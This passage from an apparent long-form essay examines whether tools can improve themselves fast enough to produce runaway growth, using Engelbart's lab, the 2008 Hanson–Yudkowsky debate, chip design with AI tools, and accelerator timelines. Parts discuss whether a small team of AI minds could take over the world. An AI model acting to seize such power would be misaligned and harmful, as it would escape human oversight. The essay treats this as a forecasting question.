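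In December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in a 90-minute live demonstration that people in computing later called "the Mother of All Demos". He used a mouse, which most of them had never seen, and showed them text editing on a screen, linked documents and a video conference with colleagues miles away. In *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Irby, one of the laboratory's engineers, credited Engelbart with the first editor that worked in two dimensions, anywhere on the screen, and with the first demonstration of people viewing a shared screen.

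The laboratory did not lead for long. According to Hanson, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. ARPA still provided some money until about 1975. Several members of the team, including English, went to Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto.

### Evidence that the tools sped up toolmaking

The clearest example of the loop is COPE, a program the laboratory finished in early 1966. Programmers used it to write, change and debug other programs at a display. COPE was itself a program, so the laboratory wrote a translator that converted its code into a form it could handle. Engelbart reported that from then on the programmers debugged and extended COPE with its own features. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that runs on its own code, but COPE helped the programmers find and fix its faults rather than making itself faster, and they still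 did the thinking. Engelbart called the debugging features very valuable but gave no figures for how much faster the work went.

On the twelve-console system, Engelbart and English took a debugger designed for a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, and made it show the latest 26 lines on a screen. They called this a trivial change and said that the debugger gained "a great deal in speed and power". Again they gave no figure, but the claim is easy to believe, because teletypes of the time printed about ten characters a second, and 26 full lines would take around three minutes. A laboratory can make this gain only once, because after the screen has replaced the teletype, the programmer's thinking takes up most of the time and a faster screen hardly helps.

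The laboratory also had a program that produced a compiler from a programmer's description of a new language. The researchers used these compilers to build the other tools in their system. The program probably saved them a lot of work, since writing a compiler by hand was a large job in the 1960s.

Many of the laboratory's other tools came from outside. It bought its computers from commercial manufacturers, used ordinary television monitors as screens, and chose a disk drive to match the one at the University of California, Berkeley, where another project was writing file-handling software. For 18 months the laboratory worked mainly on getting the new system running, which delayed the experiment the system was for. A round of improvement could take more than a year, even with no slow physical or biological process to wait for.

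To measure the loop, the laboratory would have needed to give the same programming job to two similar teams, one with its tools and one without. Repeating the experiment with each new version of the tools would have shown whether the advantage kept growing. Engelbart had once recommended this kind of study and then put it off. By his own rule, the group should have become more scientific if the gains weren't obvious after a year or so. The reports from 1968 and 1969 describe people who clearly found their tools useful, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement showing that they finished programs in half the time.

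### The dispute of 2008

Hanson began the argument on November 12, 2008, by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a business plan from an imaginary company called UberTool. UberTool wants to spend millions on its tools. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it plans to wait until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky commented that UberTool would need an innovation comparable to the first animal brains or human brains. He said he would also be suspicious of a company that made such a plan and still talked about discounted cash flow.

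The next day, in "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson gave a real example. Engelbart had understood very early that computers were unusually good at improving computer tools. He foresaw in detail what those tools would look like, then led a skilled team that built them. Hanson noted that Engelbart never expected to take over the world. But Hanson thought that if the plan could work for anyone, it should have worked for a team with such a large head start, and he asked what odds would have been reasonable at the time.

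Two days later, in "Friendly Teams", Hanson wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart do much better. He thought a tool needs a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use it. He ended by asking why a small team of AI minds should be able to take over the world if UberTool could not.

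Yudkowsky first answered in the comments on another of Hanson's posts. He said that human brains took over and Engelbart did not because of a difference in how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build up advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

On November 25, Yudkowsky suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, some of which involve improving computers. People would still have to do most of the work, and "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice", so the feedback multiplier, k, would be below 1. Much of the knowledge would also leak to other people. Yudkowsky added that the outcome might have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

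Hanson objected to the 10%. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, before offices had computers, and whether this held even when the work was making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that the figure was a generous guess at how much computers increase intelligence, and that they obviously help far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. For the question of runaway growth, he counted only "reinvestable" improvement, meaning improvement that goes into tools for making still better tools. Most office work does not contribute to such tools, however productive it becomes.

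This is a good answer about office workers, but Hanson had also asked about toolmakers, and Yudkowsky was less sure about them. He granted that people use programming languages to write better programming languages. But he noted that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, an old text editor that works without a mouse, and asked whether computer science would be so far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He said he didn't know, but suspected that any loss would come mainly from fewer people buying computers. The mouse suits his argument better than COPE or the compiler-making program would have, because programmers used both of those directly to build better software.

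### Hidden thinking and outside progress

Yudkowsky gave his full answer on November 26, in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He had read the first part of the 1962 report by then and could see why Hanson had chosen Engelbart. His main criticism was that Engelbart had mistaken the visible part of thinking for the whole. People notice the words and symbols they use but not the processes in the brain that find a good argument or imagine an apple upside down, and a better screen doesn't improve those processes.

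Suppose Engelbart expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive because he thinks typing and retyping take up much of the labor of writing. If he has overestimated that share by a factor of ten, the gain is only 2%. Most of the labor is thinking of what to say, which the word processor doesn't change. Inventing the next word processor is also mostly thinking, so a company could increase its output and find that very little of the gain carried over into better tools. Yudkowsky made up the factor of ten for the example, and nobody in the debate measured the actual figure.

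Yudkowsky also admitted to "reading heavily between the lines of one single paper". Engelbart had written about unconscious mental processes, though he was thinking mostly of the irrational ones that clinical psychologists study. He thought they influenced a large part of what people do every day, and that early research might have to work around them. He also did not expect a faster typewriter to be enough, so he wanted to change language and methods as well. Their real disagreement is about how much a person's thinking can improve when everything outside the head gets better. The brick experiment is weak evidence on this question, because a bad tool can severely hinder good thinking even if a good tool can't do much to improve it.

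Yudkowsky also criticized Engelbart for picturing users like himself. He cited the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, a small feature in which 43 people had a say. They debated for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Yudkowsky thought that one gifted designer could have done better, but that such designers are rare and that no software can turn an ordinary person into one. If he is right, a laboratory cannot get more good toolmakers by making better tools.

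His remaining argument is about size and does not depend on any theory of the mind. If a team's tools make it 50% more productive, and this leads to a further 10% gain, which in turn leads to another 1%, the team becomes about 67% more productive overall. A team of 12 can then do the work of 20. If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the problem, the team is competing with 12,000.

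Such a team also could not apply its private gains to most of the progress it depends on. Suppose its tools improve by 100 units a year, of which it makes one and gets 99 from the rest of the industry. If the team becomes 50% more productive, it makes 1.5 units, and the total rises to 100.5, a gain of only 0.5%. To double the speed at which its tools improve, the team would have to become 101 times as productive. Yudkowsky chose the 1% for illustration, but a small share is plausible for a laboratory that bought its computers and relied on Berkeley for some of its software. He thought that a gain of 0.5% would easily go unnoticed among everything else that speeds up or slows down research, since universities and companies routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential.

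Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agree on this point, since Hanson's thousands of small insights and Yudkowsky's 99 units both describe a dependence on other people. They disagree about whether an AI would share it. Hanson expects a small group of AIs to need the outside world's contributions, as Engelbart did. Yudkowsky thinks this would change if UberTool were itself a mind, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing. Engelbart's laboratory can't settle the disagreement, because a few people did all of its thinking and their number did not grow when their tools improved.

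The case doesn't give a precise value for k either. The laboratory had its twelve-console system for only a few years before it lost most of its funding. Suppose it completed three rounds of improvement in that time, and the first made the team 10% faster. If k was 0.9, the next two rounds added 9 and 8.1 percentage points, for a total of about 27. If k was 1.1, they added 11 and 12.1, for a total of about 33. The first loop is dying out and the second is growing without limit, but after three rounds nobody could have told them apart without careful measurements. If k had been 3, the total would have been 130 percentage points, and the team would surely have noticed. Engelbart's experience is therefore good evidence against a very strong loop in a small team with tools of this kind, but little evidence either way about a weak one.

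The loss of funding makes the outcome harder to interpret. A team with a strong improvement loop can still run out of money before its results impress anyone, especially if, like Engelbart, it shares its inventions and makes little attempt to profit from them. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had achieved a good part of what he set out to do, since "computer mice did take over the world". The mouse spread slowly, as companies worldwide copied the idea and sold it to everyone, including one another.

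## Computers that design computer chips

Engelbart's laboratory bought its computers from other companies, so its researchers could improve their software but not the machines that ran it. Chip companies come closer to a closed loop, because their engineers design each new processor on computers that contain earlier ones. A modern processor is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Since the 1960s, engineers have doubled the number that fit on a chip roughly every two years. People call this trend Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, though many writers give the doubling time as 18 months.

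### From a specification to a working chip

People first decide what a chip should do and how its main parts should work together. Engineers then describe its behavior in a hardware language, much as programmers write code. Software converts this description into a network of simple logic circuits, assigns each one a place on the silicon, and routes the wires between them. Other programs simulate the chip, estimate whether every signal arrives in time, and verify that the layout still behaves as described.

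Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, but no computer could test one exhaustively. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that a chip with 128 binary inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible input combinations. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10²² years. Engineers use logical proofs and selected tests instead, so better methods may help them more than faster machines.

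Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that designing a chip takes 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced ones. Designing a chip for the "3-nanometer" generation costs $600 million to $650 million, more than half of it for human labor.

When the engineers finish the design, they send it to a factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, which are stencils for printing each layer of the chip with light. It then builds the chip on a disk of silicon called a wafer. For every layer, machines coat the wafer, expose it through a mask, etch away part of the surface and add new material. Each layer goes on top of the last, so the factory has to make them one at a time. If a wafer needs 60 layers and each takes a day and a half, it spends 90 days in the factory.

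Masks take roughly a few weeks to make, an advanced wafer takes two to four months, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. Faster computers do little to shorten any of this. A factory can reduce the time an urgent batch spends queueing by moving it to the front, but this doesn't speed up the chemical reactions. If the finished chips have a serious fault, the engineers may need to make new masks and repeat the manufacturing process. A wafer holds many chips and can include several designs, but this doesn't make any result arrive sooner.

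### Intel with older and newer computers

Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* partly to answer Tim Tyler, a commenter who thought Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using only computers from 1998, or using computers from 2018 that were sealed so the engineers couldn't learn how they worked. If the recursion were strong, the next generation of chips should arrive much later with the older computers and much sooner with the newer ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. He believed Intel spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, and he invited anyone who worked there to correct him.

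The two guesses are less consistent than they seem. At one doubling every 18 months, computers get about 100 times faster in ten years. If machines that much faster save only a month, the engineers must spend only about one month of the 18 waiting for computers. On machines 100 times slower, that month of computing would take 100 months. To finish in 19 months, Intel would have to do the computing in two, which would take 50 times as many of the old machines and a way to divide the work among them. Yudkowsky did expect Intel to link old computers together, and thought it could easily afford to.

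A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, said that few people could write programs that ran well on many processors, and that changing such programs was harder still. He thought progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. The slowest signal path in a chip limits the speed of the whole chip, and engineers find that path by simulating the physics. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller safety margin. Jed also described a colleague who programmed an electron microscope to show the electric charges moving in a working chip, and used it to find manufacturing faults that nobody had been able to diagnose.

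When Yudkowsky asked for a rough estimate, Jed said that computers from ten years in the future might let Intel complete its design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about developing new manufacturing processes, which takes many physical experiments, so he conservatively assumed that faster computers would not speed that up at all. He noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. The engineers had used their extra computing power to handle the complexity.

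Jed's estimate is closer to Yudkowsky's position than it appears. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which the manufacturing process determines. If the computers of 2018 had sped up design a hundredfold without improving manufacturing, doubling that number would still have taken 18 months. Intel would have had many more designs to choose from, and Jed expected it to try much stranger ones, such as chips that calculate with probabilities or with more values than 0 and 1. With the computers of 1998, Intel would have had to stick to cautious designs.

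Yudkowsky told Jed he hadn't known how much Intel relied on physics simulations. He asked whether Moore's law would slow down, since individual processors had stopped getting much faster and manufacturers were putting several on each chip instead. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Jed replied that Intel could probably divide most of its simulations among multiple processors. Another commenter found this too convenient, because if computing power was the main limit, parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's law on schedule.

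Moore's law did slow at Intel over the following decade, but mostly because of manufacturing problems. The company had planned to produce chips with its 10-nanometer process by about 2016 but did not do so in volume until 2019. Its engineers' access to newer computers, including those of 2018, did not prevent the delay.

Tyler objected instead that Yudkowsky was testing only a small part of the loop. Intel's chips also help people elsewhere write design software, make other components and post useful information online, all of which helps Intel's engineers. Tyler is right that a test that gives new computers to one company would miss these effects. But a loop that runs through the whole economy is much closer to Hanson's picture of growth than to one in which a single company races ahead.

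### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky next imagined a case in which the loop would certainly be strong. In it, the engineers are uploads, meaning computer simulations of human brains, and they run on the chips they design. When the chips get twice as fast, so do the engineers. The rest of the population runs on the same chips and keeps buying new ones and paying for factories.

Let *t* be time on an ordinary clock and *s* the speed of the chips. For human engineers, Yudkowsky writes Moore's law as

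s = eᵗ

where one unit of time is as long as it takes *s* to grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. With a doubling time of 18 months, that is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. He then supposes that progress depends on how much time the engineers experience, *y*, and not on the calendar. For human engineers *y* and *t* are the same, so the record of Moore's law can't tell the two ideas apart. For uploads, *y* increases *s* times as fast as *t*:

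dy/dt = s = eʸ

To solve this, multiply both sides by e⁻ʸ dt, which gives e⁻ʸ dy = dt. Integrating gives −e⁻ʸ = t − C, where C is a constant, and so

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t)

As *t* approaches C, the speed of the chips goes to infinity. If *s* is 1 at the start, C is 1, so this happens after about 26 months.

The same thing happens in steps if the engineers move to new chips only when these are twice as fast. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers still need 18 months of their own time for the next, but they now live twice as fast, so only nine months pass on the clock. The one after that takes four and a half. The total is

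18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

This is ten months later than in the continuous version, where the engineers benefit from every small improvement as soon as it occurs.

The test that Yudkowsky applied to Intel gives a very different result for uploads. If someone gives them chips from six doublings ahead, they work 64 times as fast, so they also develop the next generation 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky didn't believe that anyone could do infinite computation in a finite time, and he pointed out that his equation works for a research curve of any shape. If human engineers would get stuck for ten years before their next doubling, uploads running at 64 times human speed would get stuck for less than two months of calendar time.

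He called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. Hanson thought the model was extremely stark and left out investment and the number of workers, which even the simplest standard models of economic growth normally include. Yudkowsky agreed that cheaper computing would let people create more uploads as well as speed up the existing ones. Hanson also asked how strong an influence must be to count as "tremendous" rather than "fractional", and he saw no differential equations in the discussion of Intel. Yudkowsky replied that he was comparing two versions of a system, one with the extra feedback and one without. This makes his meaning clear, but the equations can't be used to determine whether any real group of engineers resembles the uploads.

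### Three months in the factory

Yudkowsky also assumes that robotics improves as fast as chips do, giving the uploads faster and faster sensors and mechanical hands. If the sensors and hands are the limit, he says, one can use their rate of improvement in the equation instead of the chips'. But a wafer spends much of its time in the factory undergoing chemical and thermal processes, and a faster robot doesn't shorten these, although it can load the machine sooner.

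Suppose that three of the 18 months are manufacturing time that nobody can shorten, and the other 15 are thinking and computing. After the first doubling, the 15 months shrink to 7.5, so the next doubling takes 10.5 months. The following ones take 6.75, 4.875 and about 3.94 months. The times approach three months but never fall below it. The six-month factory in Ord's toy model has the same effect.

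The first *n* doublings take 3n + 30(1 − 1/2ⁿ) months. Because each doubling needs three months in the factory, this total grows without limit as *n* does, and the speed of the chips never becomes infinite. Growth approaches a doubling every three months, or a factor of 16 each year. After ten years the uploads have achieved 30 doublings, a billionfold gain, while human engineers have managed fewer than seven, about a hundredfold gain.

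Engineers can also try to shorten the three months, perhaps by depositing layers faster or removing some of the queueing. So far the time has mostly grown, because newer processes tend to need more layers and more steps per layer. To reach infinite speed in a finite time, the uploads would have to keep shortening the factory's work as quickly as their own.

### More researchers for each doubling

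Yudkowsky's model takes Moore's law as given, but the law held for decades only because the industry put more and more research into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates research productivity for chips by dividing the growth rate of chip density by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

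"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since chip density had kept growing at nearly the same rate, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its former level. At that productivity, a workforce the size of that in the early 1970s would need about 36 years to double chip density, instead of two.

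The later researchers had far better computers, so these figures already include whatever help the loop provided. That help did not make up for the growing difficulty of the work, so the loop could not have kept Moore's law going with a constant number of people. Better computers may still have helped a lot, because productivity might have fallen much further without them.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post on an earlier draft, questions whether exponential growth is the natural thing to expect from a constant number of researchers just because it is easy to write down in a model. Over forty years, doubling every two years multiplies density by about a million. If the number of researchers rises 18-fold over that time, research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher per year, rises almost 60,000-fold. Percentage growth is the more useful measure for a feedback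 loop, though, because the question is whether better tools can sustain the growth rate without more people.

The draft that the post quotes also said 25 times rather than 18, so the estimate depends heavily on how one counts researchers. Part of the increase may be a choice. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that chip buyers might care about multiples of computing power, in which case Intel would spend whatever it took to offer them the next multiple and no more. That could explain why the growth rate stayed steady while research effort rose.

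Bloom and colleagues' figure can also be used in the model of the uploads. An 18-fold increase over 20 doublings means that each doubling takes about 16% more research than the one before. Yudkowsky's uploads bring a whole growing economy with them, so they can recruit more researchers as people did. If the number of researchers is fixed, they need 18 months of their own time for the first doubling, 20.8 for the second and 24 for the third. They also work twice as fast after each doubling, so these take 18, 10.4 and 6 months of calendar time. The total still converges, but to about 43 months instead of 36.

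The table shows how many months have passed after a given number of doublings.

| Doublings | Human engineers | Uploads | Uploads, each doubling 16% harder | Uploads, three months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 180 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 360 | 36.0 | 42.6 | 90.0 |

In this model, an 18-fold fall in research productivity delays the explosion by about seven months, but a fixed three months in the factory prevents it. Early growth would hardly show the difference, because the three kinds of upload look much alike for the first three doublings.

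### AI in the design office

AI systems now do some of the work of chip engineers. Chip-design software began to use machine learning in the early 2020s, mainly to search for better layouts once engineers had set the goals. By 2026 the three big suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all offered agents that write hardware code, run the other design programs, read the results and try again. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, established software still checks every change these agents propose. The chairman of the Chinese company Empyrean has said that its agent cut one layout task from four weeks to one, but all the published figures for speed gains come from suppliers or their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that people still define the architecture.

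The best-known system is AlphaChip, which Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini developed with colleagues at Google. It handles floor planning, the arrangement of a chip's larger blocks. AlphaChip places the blocks, receives a score for the layout, adjusts its neural network and tries again. It applies what it learns to later chips. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* credits it with reducing floor planning from months to hours. Google used it for four generations of its AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs). One of its layouts put components in a doughnut shape, which surprised the engineers but worked better than their own design.

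Other researchers disputed how good AlphaChip was. LeBigData's *Ricursive lève 335 M$ et atteint 4 milliards de valorisation* reports that Google dismissed a colleague in 2022 after he tried to discredit the work. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, found that Google's published method often did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleagues replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power.

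The two sides were partly testing different things, since a method can work very well with Google's computers and its stock of earlier designs but disappoint without them. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers found it worthwhile. Judging the strength of the loop, however, requires comparing AlphaChip with the best existing program rather than with a person working by hand. If other software could already produce an equally good floor plan in a day, AlphaChip saved very little time. Even the full saving is modest over a whole project. If floor planning takes three months of a two-year design, doing it in an afternoon still leaves 21 months of work.

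In Google's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and engineers put the new version into an upcoming TPU. Software used later in the design process had independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the change probably improved the finished chip very little. A year later the system had become a regular tool for TPU design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) mentions another circuit that went into a chip, which the company's chief scientist called "counterintuitive yet efficient", but doesn't report how much faster or more efficient it made the chip.

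AlphaEvolve's effects have been measured more clearly in software for existing chips. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinite speed-up would have saved no more than that. But the engineers could use the improvement immediately, without waiting for a factory to make new chips.

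AI has also begun to help with chip manufacturing. The chip manufacturer Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of patterns with light, run several times faster, and it can now run much larger ones. If these simulations let engineers predict how a pattern will print, they may need fewer test wafers, which would save weeks at a time.

### Tools that rewrite tools

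*VPR-Evolve* (2026) directly measures how much one design tool can improve another. VPR is a program that places and routes circuits for FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture. A team of AI agents rewrote VPR's source code to suit a particular circuit, testing each version by building the program and running it on the whole design. Across five test circuits, the new versions cut VPR's running time by up to 79%, wire length by up to 18% and the slowest signal path by up to 10%. The best gain on a combined score for circuit speed, wire length and running time was 2.7%.

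Much of the saving in running time could be achieved just by tuning the original program's settings. Compared with the original after an automatic search for its best settings, the agents' versions cut the running time by at most 8%. They still made the slowest signal path up to 6% shorter, so rewriting the code achieved something that tuning could not. Many of the changes also helped with other circuits, which is necessary for the gains to carry over to the next round of a feedback loop. But a chip that is a few percent faster would speed up the next round by only a few percent, and would not necessarily lead to another improvement of the same size. On its own, this suggests a feedback multiplier far below 1.

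Other groups have used AI for whole designs. In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. The company runs Redwood on an FPGA, which is slower than a custom chip but lets engineers test a design on real hardware the same day, without waiting for a factory to make a chip.

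In November 2026 a startup said that AI agents had designed a processor called Frostbite with an entirely new architecture. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that in tests before manufacture Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple kind of processor that executes instructions strictly in sequence. On 15 programs that the AI had not tuned for Frostbite, the ratio was 3.83. The gain is large, but fast modern processors are not in-order cores, so this comparison doesn't show that Frostbite would beat them.

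OpenAI has taken a design further with Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. *Inside Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip* reports that the company went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly by using its own models, and that samples are already running in the laboratory. In early tests, the chip does more work per watt than current AI chips. Nine months is half the shortest time Sequoia gives for designing a leading-edge chip, but OpenAI's models don't explain all of the difference, because a chip for one narrow purpose is easier to design than a general one.

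### A chip in a week

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build a complete loop in which AI models design chips and "those chips, in turn, train more advanced AI models" (Ricursive Intelligence, 2025). The company raised $335 million within months. Its system works on the whole chip at once, whereas most design software splits a chip into dozens of blocks and improves each separately. In November 2026 Ricursive released a general version of the AI model behind its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports very good results for the model's size, but they are for programming and give little indication of how much better or faster the company's chips will be.

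Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Goldie told an audience in October 2026 what might happen if designing a chip took a week. If manufacturing and testing take five months, a full round with a two-year design takes 29 months, and manufacturing and testing account for 17% of it. With OpenAI's nine-month design time, the round takes 14 months and that share rises to 36%. If the design takes one week, the round takes a little over five months, and the engineers spend about 95% of it waiting. That is 5.5 times as fast as the round with a two-year design, and designing the chip in an hour would raise the figure only to 5.8. Someone would also have to install the chips and train a model on them before the next round could begin.

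In Goldie's example, a company that needs two years to design a chip has to be very selective, but one that needs a week could make a wider variety, including custom chips for spacecraft, virtual-reality headsets or biological computing. Jed had briefly wondered in 2008 whether Intel would use its extra computing power to produce hundreds of times as many designs. The factory could make many of them in parallel, and engineers could compare the results before choosing what to try next. But each design needs its own mask patterns, and a full set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, so engineers would first have to narrow down the designs in simulation.

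## Particle accelerators: a wider range to explore, and longer waits

A chip comes back from the factory within months, but particle physicists wait decades for a new record-setting accelerator. They keep building them because a collision can turn its energy into new particles, and heavier particles need more energy. Physicists measure this energy in electronvolts (eV), where one eV is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt. An MeV is a million eV, a GeV a billion and a TeV a trillion. Each rise in energy widens the search space to include conditions that nobody could test before.

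### From a small magnet to a 27-kilometer ring

The simplest way to accelerate a proton is to send it once across a very high voltage, but high voltages cause sparks. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, instead used a modest voltage many times. In his cyclotron, a magnet bent the protons' paths into circles, and an alternating voltage pushed them each time they crossed a gap between two hollow electrodes. Faster protons moved in wider circles, so every lap took the same time and the pushes stayed in step with the protons. In January 1932 a cyclotron 32 centimeters across brought protons to 1.22 MeV, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018).

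This stops working as the protons approach the speed of light. They then gain energy without gaining much speed, so their laps take longer and they fall out of step with the voltage. In the 1940s engineers first adjusted the frequency of the voltage to match. Then they built synchrotrons, which strengthen the magnetic field as the protons gain energy to keep them on a single circle. A synchrotron needs only a ring of magnets, whereas a cyclotron's magnet has to cover the whole disk.

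The next obstacle was that beams spread out. Early synchrotrons focused them so weakly that the machines needed wide pipes and enormous magnets, and *Collider Experiment* reports that physicists in the early 1950s expected a limit of about 10 GeV. In 1952 three American physicists found a way around it, which the Greek engineer Nicholas Christofilos had discovered independently. One magnet squeezes the beam horizontally and spreads it vertically, the next does the reverse, and together they squeeze it strongly in both directions.

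Physicists then began to collide two beams. When a proton of energy E hits a stationary proton of mass m, most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for new particles is only about

√(2E × mc²)

where mc² is roughly 1 GeV. If two such protons meet head-on, all of their energy, 2E, is available. In the example that Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, give, a 7,000 GeV proton yields about 120 GeV against a stationary target and 14,000 GeV against a proton coming the other way. The first colliders began operating in the early 1960s, and one of them was only four meters around.

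For protons near the speed of light, the energy of a beam in GeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in meters. Superconducting magnets raised the field. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, opened a proton–antiproton collider in 1981 with ordinary magnets of 1.3 tesla. Fermilab's Tevatron used superconducting magnets of 4.2 tesla and reached three times the energy in a slightly shorter ring. CERN's Large Hadron Collider has a 27-kilometer ring with a bending radius of 2,804 meters and magnets designed for 8.3 tesla, which gives 7,000 GeV per beam.

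The LHC is about 30,000 times as wide as Lawrence's cyclotron, and its protons have about five million times the energy. Size therefore accounts for a factor of 30,000 and better technology for a factor of nearly 200, not counting the large gain from colliding beams. *The International Linear Collider* (2007) describes a talk in which Enrico Fermi imagined an accelerator as big around as the Earth, with 2-tesla magnets. If its beam had hit a stationary target, about 3 TeV would have been available to make new particles. The LHC, which collides two beams, has reached 13 TeV.

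### The Livingston plot

Stanley Livingston, who built early cyclotrons with Lawrence, plotted the energy of accelerators against the year they started. On a logarithmic scale, the curve for each type rises steeply and then levels off as that type nears its limit. By then a newer type has usually overtaken it. A line drawn along the tops of these curves is nearly straight, so the highest energy reached has grown almost exponentially. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, puts the rise at about 33-fold per decade for six decades, which is a doubling about every two years, the pace of Moore's law.

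Palmer's figure is for "equivalent beam energy", the energy a beam would need to reach the same collision energy against a stationary target. It grows with the square of the collision energy, so a 33-fold rise means collisions became about six times as energetic. Shiltsev and Zimmermann plot collision energy directly, for colliders only, and find a tenfold rise per decade until the early 1990s.

Since then the record energy has fallen far below the line. The Tevatron began colliding beams in 1987 and reached about 2 TeV. If energy had kept growing tenfold per decade, its successors would have reached 400 TeV by 2010, but the LHC began research that year at 7 TeV. Shiltsev (2012), in *High energy particle colliders*, wrote that progress had greatly slowed while the machines had become much larger and more expensive. No new principle has replaced superconducting magnets in large proton machines.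 Engineers can still build a wider ring or stronger magnets, but energy rises only in proportion to each.

Politics also contributed. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which was already under construction and would have reached 40 TeV. If it had started around 2000, it would have been almost exactly on the old trend.

### Decades from proposal to data

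Lawrence had the idea for the cyclotron in 1929, and less than three years later he had accelerated particles to more than a million electronvolts. CERN's proton–antiproton collider took five years to build, according to *The LHC Timeline* (2017), and it reused the tunnel and magnets of an existing accelerator. CERN's next collider, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), needed a new tunnel. LEP took 13 years from the first study to start-up, six of them after ground-breaking, according to the *Report of the ICFA Beam Dynamics Workshop 'Accelerators for a Higgs Factory'* (2013).

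The timeline of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Jenni's *Experimental Facilities at the High Energy Frontier* (2017) begins with a workshop in 1984. CERN approved the machine in 1994 and sent the first beam around it in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty connection between magnets caused damage along 600 meters of the ring. Repairs and improvements took 14 months, according to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*, and research began in March 2010. In 2012 the experiments found the Higgs boson, which physicists had built the LHC mainly to look for.

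| Collider | Start of planning or study | First data | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEP | 1976 | 1989 | 13 |
| LHC | 1984 | 2010 | 26 |
| FCC-ee (proposed) | 2014 | 2045–2050 | 31–36 |
| FCC-hh (proposed, after FCC-ee) | 2014 | 2074 | 60 |

These periods overlap because physicists plan the next machine while they are still building or running the current one. CERN planned LEP's tunnel with room for a later proton collider, and the LHC now occupies it. Drexler calls this kind of planning "design ahead", and it worked here because the LHC's design depended little on what LEP found. Even so, 21 years passed between the first data from LEP and the first from the LHC.

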